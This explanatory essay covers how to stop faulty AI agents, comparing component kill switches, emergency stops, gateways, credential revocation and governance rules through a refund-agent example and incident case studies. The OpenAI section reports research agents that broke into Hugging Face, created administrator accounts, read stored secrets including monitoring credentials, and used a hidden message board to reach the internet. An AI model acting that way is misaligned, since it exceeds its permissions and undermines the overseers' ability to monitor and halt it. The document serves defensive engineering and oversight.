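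Revoking a token at the company that issued it may not be enough either. Many services check only a token's digital signature and expiry time, because asking the issuer about every request would be slow. Such a service may accept a revoked token until it expires. The shop needs to know in advance which kind of check its payment provider makes.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the problem. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended short-lived credentials in interim advice on AI agents published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If tokens last five minutes, a job can continue for at most five minutes after the issuer refuses to renew its token. But every job then needs a new token every few minutes, so a failure at the issuer would halt healthy jobs too.

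The NCSC also advised giving each agent its own identity. If version 8 shares a payment key with the staff's refund screen, revoking the key also stops staff from using that screen to pay refunds. An agent may hold several credentials at once. The NCSC's list includes API keys (long-lived codes that identify a program), permissions that a user has granted to an app, keys for logging in to other computers, and sessions that are already logged in. If an administrator revokes the payment key but forgets the email key, version 8 can still send emails promising refunds that it can no longer pay.

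### Refusing calls at a gateway

The shop can instead send all tool calls through a gateway, a program that receives each call and either forwards or refuses it. The gateway holds the credential for the payment provider, and the agent has no access to it. To stop the 40 jobs, an operator adds a rule that refuses their calls.

A gateway can be much more selective than revocation. It could refuse payments but still allow order lookups, or refuse every call from one job. Its log shows which calls it forwarded before the rule took effect, which helps the shop work out what effects those calls may still have.

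A gateway only controls the calls that pass through it. Many agents can run commands or small programs they write, and such a program could contact the payment provider directly if it found a valid key. The NCSC advises that networks refuse connections by default, where possible, and allow only those on an approved list or through a suitable proxy, which would block this direct contact. Even then, the gateway cannot recall a payment request it has already forwarded.

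### Cutting network and model access

The NCSC also advised organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the systems that run the model. The agency describes this as interim advice and says formal guidance will replace it. It also recommended running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible. An operator could then cut off one without disturbing the others.

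An agent that has lost access to its model can still carry out the last action the model chose. If that action started a long script, the script will run to the end. The operator also has to block any fallback model, which could otherwise keep the job going.

Cutting the network stops far more, including access to services that the shop doesn't know the agent uses. The agent can still change or delete files on its own computer. Some firewalls also apply a new rule only to new connections, so a connection the agent has already opened may stay open.

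An operator who cuts the agent's network may need that network to send cancellations, collect logs and check that the processes have ended, so a separate management connection should stay up. If the agent's software has queued failed calls to retry, it may send them all within seconds when the network returns. Radio-controlled machines are subject to a rule that a returning link must not restart the work, and the same rule would suit agents.

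### Sub-agents, retries and restarts

Stopping all 40 processes may not stop the work, because other parts of the system may restart it or already be doing some of it.

Stopping an agent may not stop its sub-agents. On an ordinary Linux computer, killing a program does not, by default, kill the programs it started. In Temporal, terminating a workflow also terminates its child workflows by default, but a developer can choose to let them continue. For sub-agents at other companies, the shop can use the A2A Protocol to list its tasks and cancel each one. Each page of the list contains at most 50 tasks by default, though the caller can request up to 100. If each of the 40 jobs had delegated two tasks, a script that read only the first page at the default size would miss 30 of the 80.

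The shop should prevent the jobs from starting anything new before it lists and cancels the existing sub-agents. Otherwise, a job may start another sub-agent between the listing and the cancellation. Stopping everything is easier if every sub-agent carries the ID of the original job and checks, before each action, whether someone has stopped that job.

Queues can also restart killed jobs, as a scheduler's retries do. Many queues give a job to another server if the first server stops without confirming that the job has finished, and a killed job looks the same as a crash. A job that hasn't yet reached an agent is easier to cancel. According to *CancelTask*, the documentation for task software from the defence company Anduril, the system immediately cancels a task it hasn't yet sent to an agent, but if it has already sent the task, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible.

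Kubernetes also usually keeps a set number of copies of a long-running service going and starts another if an operator deletes one. To stop the service, the operator has to set the number to zero. Scheduled tasks need a separate command, since suspending a schedule in Kubernetes prevents future runs but doesn't stop those that have already started. An agent may have created the schedule itself, for example to check the next morning whether a customer's money has arrived.

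The common remedy is a stored record that a job has been stopped. The queue, the scheduler and every program that can start or resume work must read it, and only a person may clear it. The operator should write this record before killing anything, because otherwise the job may restart before the record exists.

### How many actions happen before the stop

The number of actions that a faulty agent takes before it stops depends on how many jobs are running, how fast they work and how long the stop takes:

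```
A = N × r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_effect) + F
```

A is the number of actions taken after the fault begins, N is the number of jobs, and r is the number of actions each job takes per minute. The three times are the minutes needed to detect the fault, decide to stop, and put the stop into effect. F is the number of actions still in flight when the stop takes effect.

If the whole process takes the shop ten minutes, its jobs make 40 × 3 × 10 = 1,200 calls, plus those in flight. Together the jobs make two calls a second, so if a typical call takes 3 seconds, about 6 are in flight at any moment.

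The formula holds only if the number of jobs and their speed stay the same. A fault that makes each job start two sub-agents could triple N, and an agent that repeats a failing call could raise r well above 3. The formula also counts harmless lookups as well as payments. If each case takes 30 calls and includes at most one refund, 1,200 calls include at most about 40 refunds.

Suppose that, of the ten minutes, detecting the fault takes 6, deciding to stop the agent takes 3, and the stop takes 1 to take effect. Making the stop instant would prevent only 120 of the 1,200 calls, while detecting the fault in 1 minute would prevent 600. A team that speeds up the stop before improving its monitoring may therefore be working on the smallest part of the delay.

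A slow mechanism can still become the largest part. The table shows the calls that the shop's jobs would make after the order to stop, excluding those already in flight. Unless noted otherwise, the shop has already switched version 8 off for new cases.

| Stop | Assumption | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Every job ignores it and finishes normally | About 600 |
| Cancellation by the program | The program checks before each call | None |
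| Deletion in Kubernetes | The jobs ignore the signal and use the full 30 seconds | Up to 60 |
| Disabling new tokens only | Each job already has a one-hour token | About 600 |
| Disabling new tokens only | All jobs share a token with 30 minutes left, and nobody has switched version 8 off | About 3,600 |
| Refusal at the gateway | The rule takes 5 seconds to reach every gateway server | About 10 |

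#### Is an emergency stop too late?

Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud provider AWS, argued in a blog post on 23 November 2026 that companies should look to better engineering for safety rather than a kill switch. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that he thinks a system should keep outcomes under control regardless of what is running inside it. Garman compared a stop to a car's emergency brake, a last resort, while the ordinary brakes and steering keep the driver safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*.

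He has a commercial interest, since AWS sells the infrastructure on which companies build such systems. He also called for companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to Moore's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026). But the arithmetic supports much of what he says. In the shop, 1,200 calls and about 40 refunds go through before the stop takes effect, and most of the delay comes before anyone orders it.

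Detection may also fail altogether. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. The refund agent isn't hiding anything, so its fault should be easier to notice. Still, if nobody notices a fault, the detection time in the formula has no limit, and a fast stop doesn't help.

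A preventive control applies from the agent's first action. Garman recommends giving an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. If the shop limited version 8 to £50 per refund without approval, the 40 refunds could cost it at most £2,000.

However, the limit allows a £40 refund whether or not it is correct. Without a stop, version 8 would work through all 240 cases and could pay out £12,000, plus refunds on new cases. The limit caps the cost of each mistake and the stop caps the number of mistakes, so losses would still be large if either were missing. The objection is therefore a good reason to spend money on prevention first, but not to leave out the stop.

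An automatic stop combines some of the advantages of both. Suppose half of all cases normally end in a refund, but version 8 approves a refund in every case. The shop could pause payments whenever at least 18 of the last 20 cases have ended in a refund. At four cases a minute, the pause would come within about five minutes, without waiting for a manager. That would roughly halve the number of refunds. The same rule might stop an agent that is working correctly the day after the shop sold a batch of broken kettles.

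Garman doesn't propose giving up the emergency stop as a last resort. He also called for developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. Both practices would make an emergency stop quicker and more reliable.

### Work left unfinished

After the jobs stop, the shop has 40 cases at different stages. How much repair they need depends partly on where each job stopped.

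| The job stopped after | State of the case | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | Nothing has changed | Give the case to staff |
| Sending the payment request | The customer may or may not have the money | Ask the payment provider |
| Receiving confirmation of payment | The money is on its way, but the accounts don't show it | Record the payment, then review the decision |
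| Recording the payment | The accounts are right, but the customer hasn't heard | Review the decision before writing to the customer |

#### Stopping at once or at a safe point

An immediate stop can leave a case in any of these states. A stop can instead let each job continue to a safe point, where its records match what has happened. The refund agent is at a safe point just before it requests a payment and just after the shop has recorded the payment.

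A stopped job should not start a payment, but it may finish recording one. This rule delays the stop by only a few seconds, and no new refund goes out. If the shop instead let every job continue to its next safe point, a job that had just recorded a lookup might make a payment to get there.

The job also needs a deadline. If the accounts database isn't responding, a job waiting to record a payment could wait for hours, and the operator would have to end it by force. Waiting for a safe point also works only if the agent can be trusted to reach it. If an attacker had taken control of version 8, the shop should cut off its access immediately, even though that would leave the records untidy.

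#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state that another program or a person can continue from. Many systems save one after each step. That is too late for a payment, because if the job stops after sending the request but before saving the result, the checkpoint has no record of the payment.

The job should therefore save a note before it acts, such as "about to pay £40 for order 517, reference R-517", and another when the provider replies. If only the first note exists, the outcome is unknown, and staff know which payment to investigate. Many payment providers also recognise a repeated reference, so if someone resends the same request with R-517, they return the original result and do not pay twice.

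A checkpoint saves the agent's mistakes along with its progress. If version 8 wrongly approved a refund and then stopped, a repaired version that resumes from that point will pay it. The shop should restart such cases from before the decision, or have staff check the decision before the agent resumes.

#### Cancelling effects that have already happened

The shop needs compensating actions to offset work that has already taken effect. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise these actions, which they called a saga. A saga splits a long operation into smaller steps, and developers write a compensating action for each step in advance. If the operation fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

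A saga for the refund agent would pair the payment with a request to reverse it, and the entry in the accounts with a correcting entry. The email to the customer can't really be reversed, and the shop can only send another one to apologize. It makes sense for the agent to leave steps like this until the others have succeeded.

The choice of stop affects whether this clean-up can run. Cancelling a Temporal workflow lets its code carry out the compensating actions, but if the workflow is terminated, some other program or person has to do the work. Revoking credentials can also prevent clean-up, for example if the shop revokes the only key that can reverse a refund. Recovery should have its own key, which the agent never holds.

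Compensation can also make matters worse. If version 8's records are wrong, a program that uses them to reverse refunds may take money back from customers who were entitled to it. A reversal that runs twice could take the money twice. The shop could check 40 cases by hand, though slowly, but for 40,000 it would need an automatic process, which it should test on a few cases first.

#### Keeping the evidence

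Staff can't tell which refunds were wrong without knowing what each job did and why. Ending a process destroys its memory, and deleting its pod in Kubernetes normally removes the logs stored there. The agent's program should therefore send its log to another system as it works. The log should include the text the model read, the actions it chose and the replies from each tool.

Suspending an agent's process keeps more evidence than killing it, because the operator can then copy its memory and files. A suspended process runs no code, but the agent's credentials may still be valid, so the operator should also revoke them in case somebody resumes the process by mistake.

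#### A refund already on its way to the bank

Suppose one job sent a payment request at 10:09:58, two seconds before the stop. The gateway logged the outgoing request but received no reply. The shop should look up the original reference in the payment provider's records before trying again, because the payment may have gone through and a second attempt under a new reference could pay the customer twice.

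If the provider never accepted the refund request, there is nothing to reverse. If the provider has accepted it but not yet sent the money to the bank, it may be able to cancel the refund. Some providers don't allow cancellation, and others allow it only for a short time. Staff should try to cancel pending refunds before they repair the accounts or write to customers, because a refund is harder to recover once it reaches the bank.

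Once the money has reached the customer's account, the shop generally can't take it back on its own. It can ask the customer to return the money or, if its terms and the law allow, charge the customer again. For a £40 kettle, writing off the loss may cost less than either.

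## Why each stop needs its own mechanism

Suppose the fault in version 8 appears on a day when refund cases are harder than usual. Each case takes 40 minutes instead of 10, so the 40 running jobs have 20 minutes left on average. The rest of the example is unchanged, so each job still makes 3 tool calls a minute and 200 cases are waiting. The manager can use the production kill switch, the emergency stop, both or neither.

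### Four outcomes

If nobody stops anything, the running jobs make 40 × 3 × 20 = 2,400 more calls. A job finishes about once a minute, and the scheduler replaces it with a case from the queue. Each of the 200 waiting cases takes 120 calls, or 24,000 in total. The last one finishes after four hours.

If the shop only switches version 8 off, the 200 waiting cases go to the fallback. But the 40 running jobs still make their 2,400 calls, including up to 40 wrong refunds, while the settings page shows version 8 as off.

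If the shop only stops the jobs, the scheduler fills the 40 free places from the queue, on version 8. An operator who notices this can stop the new jobs, but the scheduler will refill the places. Emptying the queue this way would take six stops and interrupt all 240 cases, including 200 that had not started at the first stop.

| Stop used | The 40 running jobs | The 200 waiting cases | Tool calls still to come | Wrong refunds, at most |
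|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Finish on version 8 | Run on version 8 | 26,400 over 4 hours | 240 |
| Production kill switch only | Finish on version 8 | Go to the fallback | 2,400 over 40 minutes | 40 |
| Emergency stop only | End | Run on version 8, 40 at a time | 24,000 over 3 hours 20 minutes | 200 |
| Both | End | Go to the fallback | None | Only those already in flight |

The counts don't include cases that arrive later. Without the production kill switch, those cases also go to version 8, so the refunds continue until somebody withdraws that version.

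In this example the production kill switch alone prevents ten times as many calls as the emergency stop alone. That ratio depends on the shop's workload:

```
calls left by the production kill switch alone = N × r × L
calls left by the emergency stop alone         = Q × r × D
```

N is the number of running jobs, L is the average minutes each has left, Q is the number of waiting cases, D is the full length of a case in minutes, and r is the number of calls a job makes per minute. If the queue were empty and the 40 jobs were research tasks with ten hours left each, they would make 72,000 more calls, and switching the component off would prevent none of them.

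When the shop needs both stops, it should start with the production kill switch. The new flag value may still take 30 seconds to reach every server. If an operator stops the jobs during that time, the scheduler may fill the 40 freed places with new jobs on version 8. The emergency stop should therefore apply to every job on version 8, including any that start after the operator clicks.

Sometimes using just one stop is the right choice. Draining a slow but accurate release needs only the production kill switch. If hidden instructions in a customer's email mislead the agent in a single case, the shop can stop that job and leave version 8 in service.

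### How the two stops differ

| | Production kill switch | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A release, tool or model, for all new requests | Particular jobs, with their sub-agents and credentials |
| State held | One flag value; refused cases stay intact in the queue | Everything each job has done, including payments with an unknown outcome |
| Safe condition | Every server refuses new work, and the fallback is handling it | No job can act, and the shop has accounted for every call already sent |
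| Cost of a false alarm | Slower or simpler service until somebody switches the component back on | Up to 40 interrupted cases to check and finish |
| Speed needed | About a minute is tolerable, since one new job starts each minute | Seconds, since the jobs make 120 calls a minute |
| Conditions for restart | Developers have repaired and checked the release, which returns in stages | Staff know the outcome of each case, and a person has cleared the record of the stop |

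The more disruption a false alarm would cause, the more evidence an operator should need before acting. If version 7 can take over at once, switching version 8 off by mistake does little harm, so the operator can act on a suspicion. A mistaken emergency stop leaves staff with 40 cases to check, which takes more than three hours at five minutes each. A control that always did both would create that work every time, and people would hesitate to use it on weak evidence. If staff are the only fallback, switching version 8 off becomes the more disruptive mistake, because it gives three people nearly seven hours of work.

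Suspending the jobs is a less disruptive way to act on a suspicion, since the shop can resume them if the suspicion was wrong. Customers still have to wait, though, and the jobs' tokens may expire.

The speeds in the table also depend on each other. If the production kill switch takes a minute to work, one new job normally starts in that time, and the emergency stop can still end it because a new job looks up the order before it pays anyone. But the number stays at one only while the other 40 places are full. If an operator stops those jobs before the switch takes effect, 40 new ones can start.

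A release and its interrupted jobs can be ready to restart at different times. The repaired release may go live at noon while staff are still waiting for the payment provider to explain five of the interrupted jobs. If one "restore" button brought back both the release and its old jobs, the shop would have to delay the release or resume those five jobs before the provider had explained them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

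Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, tried to fix a fault by removing software while the faulty system was still trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, investigated and described the incident in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The system was an ordinary program, not an AI agent. It received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. A parent order was much like an agent job, and the child orders were like its tool calls.

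In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server kept some old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once turned the old code on. On 1 August, orders with this flag worked correctly on seven servers and activated the old code on the eighth. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades without retesting the old code, which could no longer tell when a parent order was complete and so kept sending child orders.

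In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders with the flag then activated the old code on those servers too, which made the problem worse. This was in effect a rollback, and it failed because the fault was in the old code.

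Refusing new parent orders would have been a better component stop, but it probably would not have been enough, because draining works only if the remaining jobs end by themselves. The eighth server already held parent orders that it could not recognise as complete, so it might have kept sending child orders for them indefinitely.

Knight needed to stop orders from leaving the program. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

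Disconnecting the program would have blocked child orders from both old and new parent orders. The episode is therefore better evidence for a stop that works before anyone has found the fault than for two separate controls. But Knight would still have had to take the old code out of service before reconnecting the program, or the next order with the flag could have triggered the fault again.

After the orders stopped, Knight still held unintended net positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks it had sold short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. The $460 million loss came from these positions, which no stop could cancel by itself.

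### OpenAI, July 2026

OpenAI had to apply both kinds of stop after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were running in a research environment, not in a customer product. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

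| Date | What OpenAI did | Nearest counterpart in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | Stopping the 40 jobs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from starting at all | Switching version 8 off |
| 23 July | Had reports that all workloads on the model's family were shut down, and had locked the weights | Withdrawing the underlying model from every agent |
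| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference on the model and on models derived from it | Extending that withdrawal to related models |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family | Finding a forgotten copy |

A model's weights are the numbers that define it, and inference means running the model to get answers. A checkpoint here is a saved version of the model, not the saved state of a job.

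Responders began stopping the runs and disabling the test at the same time, but they did not finish blocking new runs until the next day. They needed to do both, because stopping the current runs would not have prevented new ones, and blocking new runs would not have stopped the agents already working.

Neither measure stopped the model from running elsewhere, so OpenAI also had to find every workload that used it. That was hard, because a workload could be easy to miss if it had little traffic, like the checkpoint OpenAI discovered on 29 July. A report that everything is off can only cover the copies that people know about. This may also explain the order of 25 July, which included derived models that the earlier reports may not have covered.

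Ending the runs also left some of the agents' changes in place. An agent created an administrator account on an internal system at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six other programs that the models had created. In the shop, the equivalent would be a scheduled task or sub-agent that remained after the 40 jobs ended.

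On the first day, most of the delay came before responders began stopping the runs, five and a half hours after OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Unlike an ordinary component, an agent may try to interfere with the mechanism meant to stop it, so the agent must not have access to that mechanism.

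OpenAI had already used a component stop two weeks earlier. On 5 July, it took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. The repairs had fixed the service but left the agents that compromised it largely unchanged. After the later incident, OpenAI decided on restarts separately for each workload, restricted network access, and increased monitoring. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests could not resume automatically.

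The incident shows that a response can require several stops on different targets, but not that those stops needed separate buttons. OpenAI could have prepared one order that set off all of them.

### One control with a choice of scope

Several companies sell a single control that lets an operator choose how much to stop. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, for example, can stop anything from a single request to a customer's whole account. MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* also describes a choice between a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. Operators can give the order from MuleSoft's console, from Slack or Microsoft Teams, or through another program.

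The design helps operators by giving them one place to go and keeping every stop in one record. MuleSoft gives the example of an agent that repeats tool calls. The company argues that on most platforms, the only remedy is to shut down the agent's environment, along with every healthy agent there. A control that stops only the faulty agent would leave the others running.

MuleSoft also claims that a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, because a single "Restore" returns the agent to its exact earlier state without manual repair. That may be true of an agent that only reads documents. But if staff paid the customer with the broken kettle while the refund agent was stopped, the agent could pay the same customer again, because its restored state would not include that payment.

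According to MuleSoft's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a quarantine blocks an agent's identity at model proxies, which are the gateways between agents and the models they use. An administrator has to apply the kill-switch policy to each proxy separately, and the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. This control is narrower than the block across every proxy that MuleSoft advertises, because an agent could still reach its model through a proxy without the policy.

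The scope of a stop also depends on how the shop has assigned identities. If all 40 jobs share one identity, blocking it affects all of them and should also prevent new jobs with that identity from using the model. A single order would then achieve much of what both stops do. But the scheduler would still start the waiting cases, and each would fail at its first model call, unless the shop had also set the scheduler to send them to the fallback.

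JetStream Security sells a similar control that works on permissions. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports that each agent has its own permissions, so an operator can revoke one agent's permissions while the others continue. But if the fault is in a release that many agents share, the operator has to find every agent that uses it.

MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a still simpler design with no choice of scope, in which one switch rejects every tool call through its gateway for a whole organisation. Open sessions fail at their next request, with no grace period, so the switch affects both new and running work. It also stops human users. An organisation could use it when it doesn't know which agent is at fault, but a false alarm would interrupt all staff who rely on the gateway.

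#### The five-plane architecture

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues more generally for deciding everything in one place. In most companies, the firewall, the login system and the database each apply their own rules, and each monitors only part of what an agent is doing. The database may let an agent read a confidential file, and the network may let it email someone outside the company, even though the company would never permit the two in sequence.

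In Tallam's design, a program called the reasoning plane evaluates each proposed action together with the agent's plan and history. Four enforcement planes carry out its decision: the network, the identity system, the computer the agent runs on, and the data the agent uses. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals its record of an action. It can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person or another authority, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action, wait for a condition, or undo earlier steps. If a required enforcement plane can't do its part, the action does not go ahead.

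Tallam gives the example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. If only large refunds need approval, the agent could pay out the same amount in several small credits. Tallam therefore applies the approval rule to every method of paying out value. A stop built the same way would also prevent the agent from offering store credit, which it could still do if the stop blocked only the refund tool.

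The reasoning plane could in principle perform both stops by refusing every new plan from version 8 and pausing the jobs already running. However, Tallam notes that few agent programs let another system intervene when a plan forms. Most allow it only when the agent is about to send a tool call, so new jobs would start and then stop at their first call.

When one program makes every decision, an attacker who takes it over controls them all. Tallam acknowledges this risk for the reasoning plane and describes such a takeover as "catastrophic". The proposed defence is to keep tamper-evident records outside the reasoning plane's control, which would help people discover the attack but would not prevent it.

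The evidence for the design is limited so far. Tallam built the program that makes the decisions and tested it on 5,000 randomly generated chains in which one agent passes authority to another. The program calculated the permitted actions correctly in every case, and each decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so decision time is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the test simulated the agents and the four enforcement planes, so it could not show how long a stop would take to reach a real payment connector, or what would happen if the connector failed to respond.

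### One console, separate mechanisms

A single console can serve both stops if the mechanisms behind it don't fail together. The shop could have one button that makes the settings service turn version 8 off for new cases and makes the tool gateway refuse calls from version 8's running jobs. The gateway can still stop the 40 jobs if the settings service fails, and the waiting cases still go to the fallback if the gateway rule fails.

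Suppose each mechanism fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both fail together about one time in 400. But suppose both read stop commands from the same database, which is unavailable one time in 50. The screen would still show two separate buttons, but both mechanisms would fail together at least one time in 50, which is at least eight times as often. Each joint failure would expose the shop to the full 26,400 calls.

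Even when the two mechanisms are independent, one can't replace the other. With the same figures, at least one fails about one time in ten, which leaves the shop with 2,400 or 24,000 calls. The emergency stop can't make up for a failed production kill switch, because the scheduler replaces the stopped agents. Each stop therefore needs its own backup. If the flag fails, operators could suspend the queue to block new work. If the gateway fails, they could end the running processes and revoke their credentials.

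OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its incident. It now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, and warns against assuming that any one of them is fully robust. Operators can follow this advice and still use a single console, provided they can also reach each mechanism without it. Otherwise, a console failure disables both stops.

A stop must also leave its own console working. MintMCP's organisation-wide switch leaves the administration page available, so an administrator can still log in and reverse the stop.

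### Whether two controls confuse operators

An operator in a hurry may choose the wrong button. In the refund example, pressing only the emergency stop would leave 24,000 calls to come, and the brief fall in activity might look like success. ISO's rule for machinery is that a person should be able to press the button without first working out the consequences. Given the risk of choosing wrongly, that rule is a good argument for a single button in an emergency.

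The shared name also causes confusion. ServiceNow sells software for managing office work, and its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that checks once a day for triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same records. By default, the feature only sends warnings. Even in its strictest mode, it turns off a trigger only after three consecutive days of excessive activity. A day counts as excessive by default if at least 25 records each set off the trigger five times, so the agent could start at least 375 conversations before the feature turned the trigger off.

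The feature helps limit wasted spending, but it would be useless to the shop's manager on the morning of the fault. An operator who knew only its name might wait for it to trigger.

A post on ServiceNow's customer forum groups the available controls by effect. A user can stop work in progress by canceling the running workflow from its menu, and an administrator can end the workflow at a lower level if it is stuck. An administrator can prevent more work from starting by deactivating the trigger or switching the agent's status to "off". The post lists these as options until a separate product, AI Kill Switch, becomes available.

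The shop's console could follow the same approach, with separate controls labeled "Stop new cases" and "Stop running cases" and a larger button above them that does both. An operator who isn't sure what has gone wrong would use the larger one. The separate controls would be for planned work, such as retiring a slow release, and for faults that affect a single case.

For an agent that pays out money, the larger button is a sensible default, since interrupted cases are usually easier to repair than wrong payments. An agent that controls a hospital's medicine orders might need a different default, because a half-finished order could be dangerous. The shop should choose the default for each agent before an emergency. MuleSoft gives its customers the same advice about soft and hard stops, so a company still has two decisions to make even if it has only one control.

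After the click, the console should show both how many cases are still starting on version 8 and how many of its jobs are still making calls. If no cases are starting but 12 jobs are still making calls, the operator knows that the production kill switch has worked and can move on to the backup for the emergency stop.

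## Who may order each stop, and what the rules require

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff had a chance to stop an earlier run of the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, about three weeks before the company began shutting that test down. A monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software-package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents kept using the service heavily until it failed late on 4 July.

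The staff seem to have had a way to end the run but no rule for when to use it. They may also have lacked information that colleagues had. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the message board existed.

Besides authority and evidence, Perez asks whose knowledge counts in deciding to stop. The June episode suggests that OpenAI had not settled what evidence was enough to justify a stop, and that knowledge of the message board did not reach the people who needed it.

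### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In its August report on the incident, OpenAI set out new rules for alerts. Monitoring software checks the agents' tool calls and any reasoning they write down for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

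Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert pauses unless somebody establishes that it is safe. In June, the run continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous. On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after an alert. A 30-minute limit would have removed most of that delay if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

If both 30-minute periods run in full, an hour passes before the pause. If each case takes ten minutes, the shop's version 8 would finish all 240 cases in that hour. A company whose agents move money therefore needs a shorter limit, or a rule that pauses payments first and investigates afterwards.

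OpenAI also estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A page alone would not have stopped the agents, so the benefit depends on whether staff follow the pause rule. In June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue.

OpenAI was still developing two tools to carry out such stops when it published the report. The first would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation task. This would be an emergency stop, so OpenAI would also need a way to block new runs, either within the tool or separately.

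The second tool would terminate an evaluation automatically if the people paged don't respond quickly. OpenAI can usually repeat an interrupted test, so a false alarm does little harm. If the shop used the same rule, one unanswered page at night could leave 40 refund cases half finished until morning.

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what its developers intended) to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will set severity levels and specify which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI treats approval of a restart as a separate decision, which makes sense because the person best placed to stop a run quickly may not be the best judge of whether it is safe to resume.

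For training runs, OpenAI plans thresholds that determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next one. These rules are more specific about running agents than a September proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to place outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinate checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez points out that it concerns the pace of development and does not specify how to stop a system already in operation.

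### Who should be allowed to press the button

People who are allowed to use a stop may still not use it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area transit station in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the button without asking permission, and the danger was much easier to see than a faulty refund.

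A company should therefore give particular people both the duty and the permission to order a stop. In the shop, these could be the operator on call and a named deputy. Giving other staff permission would still help. In the earlier ten-minute example, the jobs made 360 calls during the 3 minutes it took to decide to stop them. Much of that delay would disappear if the refund staff who first noticed the fault could order the stop without finding a manager.

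Perez also warns that an escalator that stops without cause can injure its riders. The shop could limit the risk from needless stops by letting any member of the refund staff pause payments, which is easy to reverse, but allowing only the operator on call to end the jobs. Restarting the jobs could require approval from both the developer responsible for the release, who can judge the repair, and somebody in accounts, who can check the interrupted payments.

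### What lawmakers mean by a stop

The European Union has enacted rules on stopping AI systems, and two US bills propose others. The EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the federal government order a stop. The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, would leave that decision to AI companies, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

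| Rule | Who orders the stop | Target | Duty to test the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee the system | A high-risk system in operation | Indirect, as part of the developer's general testing |
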